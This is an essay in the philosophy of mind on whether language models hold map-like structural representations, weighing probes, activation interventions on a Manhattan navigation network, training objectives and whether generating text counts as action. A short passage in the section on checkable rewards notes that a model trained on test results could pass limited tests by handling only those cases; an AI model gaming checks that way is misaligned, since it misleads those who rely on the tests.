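# Action guidance and decoupled use as tests of structural representation in language models

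## The four conditions and how a text predictor works

Language models are neural networks that learn to continue text, and philosophers and computer scientists disagree about what, if anything, inside them counts as a representation. Suppose a model trained only on text gives correct directions across Tokyo from Ueno to Shibuya. Does it use something like a map, or has it only learned which station names tend to follow which?

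The case is hypothetical and slightly generous to general-purpose models. *TransitLM* (2026), a benchmark for planning public-transport routes without a map, found that these models struggled even when they had to name only the stations where a traveller gets on and off. A model trained on route records did much better and often recovered the complete correct route, though its input included the coordinates of the start and end of the journey. Training on text can evidently produce the ability, but what produces the directions inside the network is a separate question. Answering it depends on what it takes for an inner structure to work as a map does.

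### What makes something a map

A structural representation is an inner structure that stands for something by sharing its pattern of relations, as a map shares the layout of a city. The philosophers Gerard O'Brien and Jon Opie gave the standard definition in 2004. It compares a system S_V, which consists of a set of objects V and a set of relations among them, with a system S_O, which consists of a set of objects O and their relations. S_V structurally resembles S_O if at least some objects and relations in S_V can be paired one-to-one with objects and relations in S_O, so that whenever one of these relations holds among the objects in V, the paired relation holds among the paired objects in O.

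Suppose points A′, B′ and C′ on a sheet of paper correspond to buildings A, B and C, and "closer on the paper" corresponds to "closer on the ground". If A′ is two centimetres from B′ and five from C′, and the pairing preserves relations, then building A is closer to building B than to building C. Someone with the paper can work this out without visiting the buildings. If the pairing also preserves betweenness, then A lies between B and C whenever A′ lies between B′ and C′.

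The definition requires only some of the objects and relations, so a map may leave out every tree and still qualify. The relations on the two sides also don't have to be of the same kind. Gerard O'Brien's *How Does Mind Matter?* gives the example of a thermostat with a metal strip that bends as the room cools. The order of the strip's curvatures mirrors the order of the room's temperatures, although curvature and temperature are different properties. Similarly, the relations among a neural network's patterns of activity may match those among streets, even though nothing in the network is laid out in space like streets.

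This definition is so loose that the three points on the paper also match any three villages, or any three coins on a table, whose distances fall in the same order. Williams (2025), in *Can structural correspondences ground real world representational content in Large Language Models?*, makes the general point that such correspondences are everywhere, and that a theory relying on them alone, without further conditions, would make almost any structure a representation of almost anything.

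The philosopher Paweł Gładziejewski (2015), in *Predictive coding and representationalism*, looked for that company in ordinary paper maps, which nobody doubts are representations. He found four properties that let them do their work:

- Structural resemblance. The map shares a pattern of relations with the terrain, and its usefulness depends on this.
- Action guidance. People act on the terrain by way of the map, and their success depends, non-accidentally, on how closely the map resembles it. An outdated map leads its user astray.
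- Decoupled use, which Gładziejewski calls detachability. The map can guide its user even when the terrain, or part of it, is absent; his own example is a man in a European flat studying a map of Tokyo.
- Error detection. Users can discover that the map is wrong, typically by failing to arrive.

He wanted a list this demanding because of William Ramsey's *Representation Reconsidered* (2007). Ramsey argued that anyone who calls an inner structure a representation must show that it functions as one, and that many structures called representations are merely links in a causal chain.

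The four conditions are meant to be applied together. A key must match the shape of its lock to open it, so its success depends on a resemblance, but no one thinks that a key represents a lock. Action guidance and decoupled use are not enough as a pair either, since a system might control its behaviour offline by means that nobody would call representational. Gładziejewski thinks that a structure with all four properties is close enough to a map to escape such counterexamples, though someone may still find a better one.

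In a companion article, *Explaining Cognitive Phenomena with Internal Representations*, Gładziejewski (2015) calls the four conditions jointly sufficient but declines to call each of them necessary, because he suspects that the concept of representation rests on typical cases and has no definition. Later in the article, however, he makes some capacity for decoupled use a minimum for any representational mechanism. On his first, more cautious position, a language model's inner structures that met only three of the conditions might still represent something, but meeting three would not guarantee it.

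Gładziejewski applied the four conditions to predictive coding, a theory on which the brain constantly predicts its sensory input using a model of what causes it. When an organism sees something striped, its brain settles on a hypothesis, such as a tiger or a plush toy, and uses it to predict sights and sounds. The organism can reduce the prediction error, which is the mismatch between expected and actual input, by revising the hypothesis or by acting to change the input. On this account, the model resembles the world in how likely each cause is to produce given sensations, how causes affect one another over time, and how common each cause is. An organism whose model did not distinguish tigers from toys would eventually treat a tiger as a toy. Gładziejewski concluded that such models meet all four conditions, though he left open whether they ever run entirely cut off from their surroundings.

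None of this was about language models, and the conclusion does not extend to them just because they are also said to predict. In the version of predictive coding he discusses, reducing prediction error serves the further purpose of keeping the organism intact. Learning to continue text has no obvious purpose of this kind. Whether language models meet the conditions has to be worked out from how they operate.

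### From text to the next token

A text predictor is a neural network first trained to predict the next token of text, even if it receives further training later. The network consists of layers of simple units joined by numerical weights. Training adjusts the weights slightly, over a huge number of examples, so that the network assigns a higher probability to the correct next token. *The Philosophy of Language Models* (Millière and Buckner 2026) gives a fuller introduction for philosophers. The outline below covers the transformer, the dominant design.

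A text predictor first cuts the text into tokens, which are whole words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary. "Shibuya" might become two or three tokens. The network then assigns each token a vector, which is a list of numbers. At this stage the vector depends only on the token, so "bank" gets the same vector whether the sentence is about a river or a cashier.

The vectors then pass through the layers, each of which updates the vector at every position. Part of the update draws on other positions through attention. Qin, Cohen and Reddy (2026), in *Cognitive Maps in Large Language Models*, describe attention as memory retrieval in which each vector produces keys, which determine whether later positions retrieve from it, and values, which are the information they retrieve. Positions can retrieve only from earlier ones, so the vector at the tenth token can draw on the first nine but not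 on the eleventh.

The result is a grid of activity vectors, one for each position at each layer. In *World Modeling in Transformers*, Beckmann, Queloz and Freitas (2026) studied a network trained only on sequences of turns through the streets of Manhattan. It has 48 layers and its vectors are 1,600 numbers long, so an input of ten tokens produces 480 vectors. Each vector can be treated as a point in a space of 1,600 dimensions. The distances and directions between these points might mirror relations among streets or stations, so they are the place to look for anything like a map in a language model.

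After the last layer, the network converts the vector at the final position into a probability for every token in the vocabulary. In symbols, it computes

P(tokenᵢ | token₁, token₂, …, tokenᵢ₋₁),

the probability of each candidate for place i given everything before it. One run from the text so far to these probabilities is a forward pass.

A forward pass produces probabilities for the next token. A separate step, sampling, then selects one token, either by taking the most probable or by drawing at random in proportion to the probabilities. The program appends the selected token to the input and runs the network again on the longer text. A reply of two hundred tokens takes about two hundred forward passes, and the weights don't change during them. Each pass can still retrieve the vectors at earlier positions, so something computed early in a reply can affect a much later word without appearing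 in the text.

Sampling can also introduce mistakes, so a wrong turn in the output does not always mean that the network computed one. When Beckmann and colleagues sorted the illegal moves that the Manhattan network made on long rides, they found that about 6 percent were unlucky draws, in which the network had given illegal moves a total probability of less than one in a thousand but the random draw landed on one anyway.

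Training usually comes in two stages. The first yields a base model, trained only to predict text on a huge body of text and code. A base model continues a document plausibly but is not much use as an assistant, since it may follow a question with more questions. The second stage trains the model further on examples of good answers, human ratings or rewards. The chatbots people use are post-trained models of this kind. Both kinds of model generate text by the same loop of forward pass and sampling, but post-training favours good answers as well as likely continuations. Millière and Buckner use the term "redescription fallacy" for inferring that a network only predicts tokens because it learned by predicting them. Their warning applies to base models too, since a training objective does not describe what the network computes to meet it.

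### Reading activity and changing it

The Manhattan case suggests that testing a network's directions is not enough to tell whether it has recovered the map. Vafa, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model*, trained several such networks on taxi routes over a street plan of 4,580 intersections. The networks nearly always proposed valid turns. But the street plan the researchers reconstructed from the outputs had streets running in impossible directions and flyovers that do not exist, and forced detours badly degraded the networks' route-finding. The researchers concluded that the networks were very far from having recovered the real map.

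Two years later, Beckmann and colleagues looked inside one of these networks and found an accurate map after all. The patterns of activity for thousands of intersections overlap, and on long, unusual rides the network sometimes lost track of which intersection it was at. Behaviour alone doesn't show whether a failure comes from a bad map or from a mistaken position on a good one. Gładziejewski had noticed the same ambiguity with paper maps, where a traveller who fails to arrive may have either problem.

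Researchers have two main ways to examine a network's internal activity. One is to train a probe, a small classifier that reads a property from the activity vectors. They record the vectors during many rides, label each with the taxi's true position, fit the probe to these examples and test it on other rides. On the Manhattan network, such a probe identified the current intersection about 98 percent of the time. Another readout recovered the latitude and longitude of intersections left out of its fitting, with an R² of 0.988, where 1 would be exact.

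That is impressive, but it shows only that an observer can extract the coordinates. The network's later layers may not use them, and Beckmann and colleagues state that they have not shown that the network does. *World Properties without World Models* (2026) shows why this matters in practice. It reports a coordinate probe on GloVe vectors, an old and simple kind of word vector built from counts of which words occur near each other. These vectors are not part of any system that navigates, yet the probe recovered a good part of the location of some 33,500 places, with an R² of 0.47 for latitude and 0.53 for longitude. Its accuracy fell most when the researchers removed the directions associated with country names. Place names tend to appear near other words associated with their region, so the counts carry some geographic information. A successful probe on the Tokyo model might be detecting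 no more than that.

An intervention deliberately removes, adds or swaps a pattern in the network's activity, then lets the rest of the computation run. If the network uses the pattern, the output should change in the way the pattern's supposed meaning predicts. In one test, Beckmann and colleagues started with a taxi one move from its goal. They subtracted the pattern for its actual intersection and added the pattern for a different one, also one move from the goal but requiring a different turn. In 93 percent of 200 trials, the network then chose the turn that was correct for the substituted intersection. It never chose that turn without the edit, and it did so 8 percent of the time when the researchers used the patterns of random intersections instead. The random edits are an important control because a large enough disturbance will change any network's output, whether or not the network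 uses the disturbed pattern.

The same experiment shows that a direction can be good for reading information from a model but much less effective for changing what the model does. The patterns that worked so well were simple averages of activity at each intersection. When the researchers instead used the directions that their trained probes had found, success never rose above 59 percent, although those probes read the taxi's position very accurately. *Capacity, Responsiveness and Alignment* (2026) reports more generally that linear probes often pick out directions that have little effect on what a model does. Restricting the probes to directions with more influence improved the median success of steering by between 17 and 118 percent, depending on the model, and reduced accuracy at detecting the concept by only 3 percent.

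Interventions also work on ordinary language models. Qin and colleagues gave models short family histories, such as that Alice has a daughter Beth and Beth has a daughter Carol. They then replaced the activity at the first "Beth" with activity recorded at "Eve" in a different family, where Eve's mother was Daisy. If the transferred activity had carried information about Eve's relatives, the models should still have treated Daisy as Eve's mother. Instead they treated Eve as Alice's daughter and Carol's mother. The replacement had transferred Eve's name but not her place in her original family tree. A probe could not have established this, because it doesn't change the network's answers.

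## What it takes for an internal structure to guide action

Swapping the patterns that correspond to two Manhattan intersections changed which turn the network chose. For action guidance, Gładziejewski also requires that success depend non-accidentally on the structure's resemblance to what it represents.

"Non-accidentally" excludes luck. A traveller with a bad map may find the right street once by chance, but over many journeys a worse map should produce more wrong turnings. Gładziejewski, in *Action Guidance is not Enough, Representations need Correspondence too*, explains this dependence in terms of intervention. If someone changed how well the map matched the city, the traveller's success would change too. The match doesn't have to be exact, but the map must resemble the city in the respects that matter for the task. An architect laying out a housing estate needs far more detail than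 a tourist, who would find most of it unhelpful.

The action that a structure guides may also be mental. People use maps to judge which of two districts is nearer or to try out routes in their heads, and Gładziejewski counts these "cognitive actions" among the actions a map can guide. This helps the case for systems that only produce text, though it doesn't settle whether producing text counts as action.

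### Guidance without resemblance, and resemblance without representation

Mark Bickhard, and Michael Anderson with Gregg Rosenberg, have tried to explain representation by action alone. They hold roughly that an inner state is a representation because of its role in guiding what a system does. Gładziejewski replies that this describes what representations are for without explaining what they are. For example, cars and trains are both for carrying people long distances, so knowing that purpose isn't enough to explain what a car is.

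He imagines three people crossing an unfamiliar city. One follows a local who knows the way, another follows a trail of little red balls that happens to lead to the destination, and the third uses a map. Each has a guide and arrives, but only the map-reader succeeds because the guide corresponds to the city's layout. If they got lost, all three could notice that they had failed to arrive, but only the map-reader could discover from this an error in a representation.

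Real and simulated creatures can resemble the traveller who follows the balls. When a small dark object moves across a frog's view, cells in its eye excite neurons in the optic tectum, a part of the brain, and the frog turns and snaps. These neurons guide the action, but Gładziejewski sees only a chain of causes from the moving object to the snap. He also cites a simulated agent that Randall Beer evolved to catch falling circles and avoid falling diamonds. The agent did this well, using a small neural network in which patterns of activity competed to control its movements. Beer found no model of the surroundings in the network and no state that reliably accompanied either shape. A theory based on guidance alone would still imply that the agent has representations.

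Requiring correspondence as well as guidance excludes these cases, but it seems to let in the key. Whether a key opens the door depends on how well it is cut, so changing the match changes the success, as the intervention test requires. But a key works by fitting the lock. Nobody consults it to learn about the lock, and it does nothing when it is away from the lock. A locksmith might work out the lock's shape from the key, but would then be using it much more like a map. The conditions on decoupled use and error detection are meant to exclude the key. A language model's inner structure could satisfy the action-guidance condition and still work more like a key than a map.

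### Exploitation

Philosophers call a correspondence exploited when a system's processing is sensitive to it and it explains the system's success. The idea owes a great deal to the philosopher Nicholas Shea, whose *Millikan's Isomorphism Requirement* (2013) uses a music class to show that a bare correspondence means little. There are 24 ways to pair four children one-to-one with four parents. All 24 pairings exist as mathematical objects, but only one matches the children to their own parents. If the children sit in a circle in the same order as their parents, and there is some natural reason for this, then anyone who can see the children can use this correspondence to work out which adult sits to the right of a given parent.

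Facchin (2021), in *Are Generative Models Structural Representations?*, restates Shea's two requirements for an exploitable correspondence between an inner structure, S_V, and an outer structure, S_O (the notation is from O'Brien and Opie's definition). The system's later processing must be systematically sensitive to the relations in S_V, and the objects and relations in S_O must matter to the system. Williams quotes Jonny Lee and Daniel Calder's three-part summary of when such a structure explains something. A system undertakes a task, such as finding its way to a location; the outcome depends on a mechanism with a component that structurally resembles things relevant to the task; and success depends on how close the resemblance is.

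Williams turns this into two questions about language models. The first, causal sensitivity, is whether the inner relations affect what the network computes next. The second, success relevance, is whether the network does better at its task because those relations match something outside it.

Shea's example of neuron colours describes a resemblance that fails on causal sensitivity. Suppose the neurons in someone's brain differ slightly in hue, and under some pairing these differences mirror relations among things in the person's surroundings. No process in the brain takes a difference in hue as input, so nothing uses the resemblance. A resemblance can also fail on success relevance. Distances between patterns of activity in a frog's brain might happen to match distances between asteroids in a remote galaxy. Even if the brain's processing were sensitive to the distances between its activity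 patterns, their match with the asteroids would not help explain how the frog catches flies.

The rat hippocampus is a more promising case. Certain cells in this brain region become active when the animal is in particular places, and cells for neighbouring places tend to be active together. In several models of how mammals plan routes, the brain uses these connections between cells to find a short route to a goal. If those models are right, the connections affect what the brain does next, and their match with the layout of the rat's surroundings explains why it reaches its goal.

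Causal sensitivity is hard to establish in a language model because the processing has to be sensitive to relations between activity patterns. Intervening on one pattern can show that the network uses that pattern, but not that it uses the distance or direction between that pattern and others, which is where the resemblance to a map would lie. The Manhattan swaps therefore don't show that the network uses these relations. Someone reading a paper map can see both Ueno and Shibuya and compare their positions, but a network's patterns for the two stations may not even be active during the same forward pass. Williams suggests that attention could help bring the two vectors together and that later layers could compute the offset between them, but he leaves it to experiments to determine whether this happens.

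Facchin's objection to Gładziejewski concerns the same link between resemblance and causes. Gładziejewski argued that the brain's generative models, its models of what causes its sensory input, resemble the world because one can describe them as graphs. The nodes of such a graph stand for causes and the links for relations among them, so the graph shares its pattern with what it describes. Facchin replies that a graph is a mathematical object with no causal powers, whereas whatever does the representing must be a physical structure. So the resemblance Gładziejewski identifies either belongs to the wrong thing or is one that no process in the brain could exploit. Facchin concludes that the argument does not show that generative models are structural representations, but he accepts that a graph might help if someone could map it onto the brain and show that it described a particular part of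 the world.

The objection is good, and it applies to any argument that infers what is inside a language model from a diagram of what the model might compute. It has less force against researchers who measure activity vectors, because a computer physically stores those numbers and operates on them. Weights are a harder case because, as Facchin points out, networks spread each memory over many connections and use each connection for many memories. Individual weights therefore lack the one-to-one pairing with things in the world that O'Brien and Opie's definition requires. Whole activity patterns, such as the Manhattan network's averages for each intersection, can still pair one-to-one with places even if every unit contributes to many patterns.

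Facchin (2021), in *The Metaphysics of Predictive Processing*, argues that a structure could meet all four of Gładziejewski's conditions without being a representation. Some simple detectors meet them, he argues, and he agrees with Ramsey that detectors do not function as representations. If Facchin is right, the conditions don't serve Gładziejewski's purpose of identifying representations. It would still be worth knowing whether a correspondence explains a model's success, since the answer doesn't depend on whether the structure counts as a representation.

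### What counts as success for a text predictor

Even if a correspondence affects the output, a different one may explain the model's success. Williams discusses experiments in which language models' activity for colour words partly mirrored the similarities among the colours. But people also use words for similar colours in similar ways. The models may therefore have exploited a match with patterns of word use, and the match with the colours may be a side effect. Deciding which match explains the models' success requires knowing what they are supposed to get right.

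Williams asks what would happen if Poland moved its capital from Warsaw to Kraków. For a while, few people would have heard the news, and most would still complete "the capital city of Poland is" with "Warsaw". A model that hadn't been retrained would do the same. Its output would predict what people write as well as before, even though it would now be the wrong answer to a question about Poland. A correspondence with the facts could therefore explain success at answering the question, but not success at predicting what people write.

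Williams notes that the philosopher J. Harding, who has proposed tests for representation in language models, is content to stipulate the task by which success is judged. That works well enough for designing an experiment, but it makes success depend on who chooses the task. Of a linguist studying word frequencies and a traveller planning a trip to the Polish parliament, one would count the output "Warsaw" as a success and the other would count it as a failure. Williams wants a standard that belongs to the system, and he looks for it in the system's history.

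The approach comes from the philosophy of biology. Frogs snap at small dark moving things, but the habit persisted because those things were usually flies, which are food. A frog that snaps at something inedible has therefore failed, even though it did what frogs are disposed to do. Appealing to this history also explains how a representation can be wrong. Millière and Buckner point out that if a frog's neural state represented whatever triggered it, a state that both flies and bees could trigger would mean "fly or bee" and could never be wrong. Shea describes three processes that can stabilise a disposition and so set its standard of success: natural selection, the disposition's contribution to an individual's survival, and learning from feedback. Language models learn from feedback, so Williams looks at what the feedback in training depends on.

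For a base model, it responds to text. The usual measure of error for one prediction is

loss = −log P(actual next token | preceding tokens),

and nothing in this expression refers to Poland. Suppose that the capital has moved but a training document still gives "Warsaw". Using natural logarithms, a network that assigned "Warsaw" a probability of 0.9 would have a loss of about 0.1. A network that favoured Kraków and gave "Warsaw" only 0.05 would have a loss of about 3, and training would push it away from the true answer. True continuations are often probable ones, but on Williams's argument it is their probability that training rewards. A base model therefore succeeds when it outputs "Warsaw".

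Further training on human ratings changes what counts as a failure. Raters compare pairs of answers, a second network learns to predict their preferences, and its scores become the reward for the language model. Developers may ask raters to favour answers that are helpful, honest and harmless. Williams argues that this training selects against false or incoherent answers because of what they mean, so a model trained this way can have the task of answering truthfully, in which case "Warsaw" would be a failure.

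Mollo and Millière (2023) reach a similar view in *The Vector Grounding Problem*. As Millière and Buckner summarise it, training on human preferences can select inner states for their contribution to factually accurate answers, and thereby give those states the function of representing the world. On this view, a camera or a robot body is neither necessary nor sufficient for representing the world, because representation depends on what the learning process selected for. *Meaning and understanding in large language models* (2023), a critical discussion of their paper, notes that Mollo and Millière also allow that some models can represent the world in limited domains without human feedback. It also asks what such a connection to the world is worth if, as they insist, it is not meant to show that the models understand anything.

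### Could a base model exploit the world in order to predict text?

Even if a base model's task is to predict text, concluding that its inner structures can correspond only to facts about text would repeat the redescription fallacy. The training objective can determine what counts as success without determining how the network achieves it. Millière and Buckner observe that a network trained only to predict text may also learn to translate or to solve mathematical problems.

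Williams describes how a base model might use facts about the world as a means of predicting text. Suppose the model has to continue a text by someone who knows little geography. It could start from an internal structure that matches the real relations between countries and capitals, then shift its prediction towards the mistakes such a writer would make. For example, an official handbook will name Canberra as Australia's capital, while a careless essay may well name Sydney, the country's best-known city. A network with one record of the facts and a way of adjusting for the writer could predict both. A different network might make the same predictions from statistics about which city names follow "Australia" in which kinds of text, with no intermediate step that tracks capitals.

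To tell these apart, Williams proposes changing the two correspondences separately. Researchers would adjust a layer's geometry to match the real country–capital relations more closely, then adjust it to match the patterns of word use more closely, and compare the effects. If the network exploits the facts, there should be some layer where improving the match with the facts helps more. The test depends on pairs such as Australia and Sydney, or Nigeria and Lagos, where the city most often mentioned with the country is not its capital.

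For a base model, the test has to count a structure as helping when it leads the network to assign higher probability to the text that people actually write, even where that text is false. On Williams's view, true answers are the right measure only for models with a different history.

The argument from training history does not rule out base models. A single record of the facts would plausibly be an efficient way to predict many kinds of writer. That is a reason to look for such a record, but it is not evidence that a network has one. Millière and Buckner call it controversial whether actual language models exploit correspondences with real-world structures.

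### Human ratings and checkable rewards

The Polish example shows a weak point in the argument for post-trained models. Raters who haven't heard about Kraków will prefer "Warsaw". Their ratings directly reward answers that seem right to them. Seeming right is correlated with truth, but so is being probable text, and Williams discounted that kind of correlation when he discussed base models. Ratings improve on text prediction in one way, since raters respond to what an answer means and can look up the facts. But how far ratings make truth the standard depends on how well the raters check.

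Some rewards don't depend on opinion in this way. Developers can train a model to write programs by running each program and rewarding the model if the program passes a set of tests. They can do the same for mathematics with a proof checker, which accepts a proof only if every step follows from the rules. For example, a sorting program with a mistake found in many online tutorials is probable text, and a rater might approve of it after a quick read, but it fails when run on a list that exposes the mistake. The reward depends on what the program does, even where most people are wrong about it.

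On Williams's own reasoning, rewarding a model for writing programs that work should strengthen the case that its task involves something beyond text. Working programs would then be part of what training stabilised, and an inner structure that mirrored the changing values of a program's variables could help explain the model's success. The case is stronger for proofs, because a program can pass a limited set of tests by handling only those cases, and training would then have rewarded passing the tests. A sound proof checker leaves much less room for this, although someone still has to state the intended theorem correctly.

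The gain is also limited to what the checker can check. Rewarding a model for correct proofs does not give it the task of being right about Polish geography. Checking directions across Tokyo against a table of stations and connections would not be enough either. If a line closed and nobody updated the table, the model would still be rewarded for routes that use the closed line.

Checkable rewards also do not settle the question of causal sensitivity. They make the standard of success clearer, but a model could meet it by recombining familiar fragments of code, without any internal structure that mirrors what the program does when it runs.

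## Whether producing text counts as action

Training can determine which outputs count as good without making them actions. A weather station's printout can be right or wrong about tomorrow's rain, but the station doesn't act on its data the way a traveller acts on a map by turning left. A language model might succeed because it has an accurate inner map and still fail Gładziejewski's action-guidance condition, if its text is only output and not action.

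### Two senses of action

Gładziejewski uses "action" in two senses. When he writes that a paper map guides action, he uses the word in its everyday sense, which is very roughly activity that results from someone's desires or intentions. For example, a traveller turns left because she wants to get to Shibuya. When he writes that the brain's model of the world guides action, he uses the word in a technical sense, to mean activity that a system controls from within and that reduces prediction error by changing the world.

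He needs the technical sense because the everyday one would make his argument circular. Part of his account of what makes an inner structure a representation is that it guides action. But an intention to go to Shibuya is itself a representation, since it is about Shibuya. If guiding action meant serving an intention, he would be explaining representation in terms of representation. Philosophers call this the homuncular fallacy, after the little man inside the head who already has the ability being explained. The technical definition avoids this problem because it mentions only errors and changes in the world.

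Gładziejewski suggests how an organism that sees a tiger might act without first wanting something. Its brain could adopt the false hypothesis that there is no tiger nearby. The senses contradict this, which produces a large prediction error, and the organism can remove the error by running away until the hypothesis is true. He compares the hypothesis to a cross on a map that marks a traveller's destination rather than her present position. *Math for AI safety* (2026) similarly describes a goal as "a prediction the agent works to make true". In its example, a creature that strongly expects a body temperature of 37°C finds cold surprising and puts on a coat.

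### Does a text predictor make its predictions come true?

Training a base model also reduces prediction error, but from the other side. Let r be the probability distribution of the texts people write and s the distribution that the model assigns to texts. *Math for AI safety* gives the average loss as

average loss = KL(r‖s) + H(r).

The first term, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how much s differs from r and is zero when they are the same. The second is the entropy of human writing, which the model can't affect. Training lowers the loss by changing s and leaves the texts unchanged. In predictive coding, this is perception, because the system revises its hypothesis to fit the signal.

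Action requires a different calculation. In active inference, the version of the theory that covers action, a system scores each possible course of action π partly by

expected surprise = −Σ p(o | π) log g(o),

where p(o | π) is the predicted probability of observing o after π, and g(o) is the probability that the system's goal assigns to o. Putting on a coat scores well because it makes a temperature near 37°C more likely. The calculation needs several possible courses of action, a prediction of where each would lead, and a goal to compare the results with.

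Suppose a base model receives "From Ueno to Shibuya, take the" and gives "Ginza" a probability of 0.7 and "Yamanote" 0.3. (Both lines serve both stations, and for simplicity each name is one token.) The program samples "Yamanote" and appends it to the input, and the next forward pass gives "line" a very high probability. The model's output has changed its next input in a way the model had predicted was possible, which looks a little like a self-fulfilling prediction.

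But generation doesn't require the network to compare what would follow "Ginza" with what would follow "Yamanote", or to measure either result against a goal. Sampling "Yamanote" also leaves no error to correct, because the next forward pass takes the word as part of the text, just as if a user had typed it.

These probabilities are also evidence against interpreting sampling as a way to avoid surprise. Using natural logarithms, the surprise of "Ginza" is −log 0.7, or about 0.36, and that of "Yamanote" is about 1.20. Random sampling picks "Yamanote" three times in ten, so the average surprise is about 0.61. Always choosing the most probable token, here "Ginza", would minimise surprise at the next step, but that rule is not part of the network, and the most likely next word can still lead to an unlikely text.

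*LLMs are not stochastic parrots* (2026) finds a minimal mechanism by which even a base model alters its own future input, but suggests that the model's generation may be closer to a reflex. That seems about right. A knee jerk moves the leg, and the nervous system then senses the new position, but the knee doesn't jerk to reach that position. The comparison would fail if a network represented a later word and chose earlier words to reach it, since the later word would then work rather like the cross on the map. Experiments on planning can test for this, but the sampling loop alone can't establish it.

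In one respect, even a thermostat comes closer to the technical sense of action, because when the room falls below the set temperature, it runs the heater until the mismatch disappears. Gładziejewski can exclude thermostats because they don't reduce error to keep themselves intact, but that requirement also excludes language models. Anyone who drops it so that language models qualify needs another reason to exclude thermostats.

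### The charge of passivity

Several of the scientists behind active inference distinguish sharply between organisms and language models. In *Generating meaning*, Pezzulo, Parr and colleagues (2024) argue that an organism's model must capture and control how its actions affect its senses, which lets the organism test its best model by intervening in the world. A child who pushes a cup off a table learns what pushing does, whereas a model trained on text gets only other people's reports of falling cups. Pezzulo and colleagues call what such AI systems learn "passive models" and consider active testing essential to genuine understanding.

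Pezzulo, Parr and Friston (2025) say in *Shared worlds, shared minds* that generative models can't choose what to read or ignore, can't direct their own learning, and have no intentions.

Before *Generating meaning* reached print, Kulveit, von Stengel and Leventov (2023), in *Predictive Minds*, had already replied that passivity is a matter of degree. They regard every token in a conversation as a "micro-action". People carry out plans that a model wrote for them, other software takes its text as input, and some of the text ends up on web pages used to train later models. A model could therefore bring the world closer to its predictions through the text it produces. They argue that it mostly lacks quick feedback on the effects of that text, because developers train a new generation only about once a year. They expected developers to make this feedback faster, for instance by training on users'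 conversations, and predicted that models would become more agent-like as a result.

The weaker part of this reply is its appeal to the text's effects on the world. A railway timetable doesn't act, even though it changes where people go and their journeys may influence next year's timetable. Consequences matter for action when they help explain why a system produces one output and not another.

Reinforcement learning makes training partly interactive, because the model learns from rewards for its own answers, so "passive" is the wrong word for this stage. Pezzulo and colleagues themselves accept that a system without a body could learn interactively, and imagine a digital sports coach that learns from athletes' performance which advice works. A model that learns to program from test results is in much the same position. However, its developers still choose the tests, so the objection that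 it has no goals of its own still applies.

Kulveit and colleagues also concede that organisms can usually tell the effects of their own movements from other events, while a language model's output becomes part of its input. They compare this with delusion of control, a psychiatric condition in which people can't distinguish their own actions from outside influences. Chat systems now help by marking which text is the user's and which is the model's, but these marks don't reliably show who produced the text, because a developer can write words into the model's turn.

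### Outputs that serve an end

Other philosophers use standards for action that don't involve prediction error. Patrick Butlin's is that a system must be sensitive to the instrumental value of its outputs, meaning what they help to bring about. During training on ordinary text prediction, a network's outputs have no such value, because the network always receives the real preceding text, whatever it predicted, and so its predictions never affect what comes next.

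Rewards for whole answers, by contrast, can give intermediate text instrumental value. Suppose a model is rewarded only when its final route is correct, and it gets more routes right when it starts by listing the lines through Ueno. Training will then make the list more likely, even though the list itself isn't rewarded. The model writes the list because lists like it led to reward during training.

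A sceptic can reply that the sensitivity belongs to the training, not to the resulting model. Once the weights are fixed, the model may keep listing lines even for a user who has said that only one is running. Better evidence of sensitivity would be the model dropping the list when it stopped being useful. Researchers can test this, which makes Butlin's standard one of the more practical ones.

Leonard Dung treats agency as a matter of degree along several dimensions, such as how far a system pursues goals and how far ahead it plans. This suits language models, because a system that reads test results and revises its program clearly has more agency on such dimensions than one that finishes a single sentence. But Gładziejewski's condition requires action, and someone who adopts Dung's approach must still decide which dimensions matter for that condition and how much of each is enough.

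### Autonomy and commitment

Barandiaran and Almendros (2024), in *Transforming Agency*, set a much stricter standard, drawn from embodied theories of mind, which explain minds through the activity of living bodies. An autonomous agent must be the product of its own activity, as an organism is when it feeds and repairs itself. It must also generate its own norms or goals, and be the origin and sustained source of its interaction with its surroundings. They conclude that a language model fails the first two conditions and partially fails the third. Its activity doesn't produce it or even directly affect it, and its goals come from elsewhere. They call it a "library-that-talks", able to take part in tasks that have a purpose without having one itself.

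This explains why nothing seems to be at stake for a chatbot when it gives bad directions, but it is less clear why something must be at stake for a structure to guide behaviour. A warehouse robot with an accurate floor plan finds the right shelf because the plan is accurate, even if engineers built the robot, repair it and tell it what to fetch. A structure could guide behaviour in systems that fall well short of the autonomous agency Barandiaran and Almendros describe.

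Some philosophers hope to give artificial systems norms of their own without giving them a metabolism. *The Problem of Meaning*, an article on active inference and artificial agency, proposes that the drive to minimise expected free energy (a quantity that includes expected surprise) could serve as such a norm. It also raises the objection that a machine built on the equations of active inference might model autonomy without being autonomous, just as a model of intelligence may lack intelligence.

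Keshet (2026), in *Why Sampling Is Not Choosing*, starts from moral responsibility. Someone who deliberately deceives a friend can be blamed because the act expresses a commitment, while someone who causes harm during an epileptic seizure usually can't. Keshet argues that commitment requires states that mean something to the agent itself, and an ability to take actions as one's own. A person who breaks a promise to come to dinner can later recognise that she broke it, whereas a thermometer that shows the wrong temperature is malfunctioning but hasn't made a mistake by its own standards. Keshet thinks language models are like the thermometer, and that random sampling doesn't change this, because it makes an output unpredictable without making anyone its author.

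Keshet is right that randomness does not settle whether the model acts, because the same question remains if the program always takes the most probable token. The rest of the argument is weaker, because it relies heavily on how models learn to predict text and Keshet states that sampling plays no part in training. That is true of training base models but not of reinforcement learning, in which a model samples answers and receives rewards for them.

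Keshet's reply to functionalists also fails to address their view. Functionalists define mental states by their causal roles, including those of states inside the system, and two systems with the same inputs and outputs could differ in these internal roles. Keshet argues only that matching inputs and outputs doesn't give a system states that are meaningful to it.

Action guidance should not require moral responsibility. A dog that takes a short cut to the park is acting, and its success may depend on how well it knows the area, but nobody holds it morally responsible for the route.

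### Reading action off behaviour

Goldstein and Levinstein (2026) ask in *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* whether language models have the stable dispositions to act that beliefs and desires require. On one view they consider, interpretationism, a system has beliefs and desires if they best explain its behaviour. Its desires are the goals that its actions promote, and its beliefs are what would have to be true for its actions to promote those goals.

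They don't think that producing only text prevents a model from acting. A person whose whole life took place through text could still want things and act on beliefs. The cognitive actions in Gładziejewski's account, such as judging a distance from a map, don't require limbs either.

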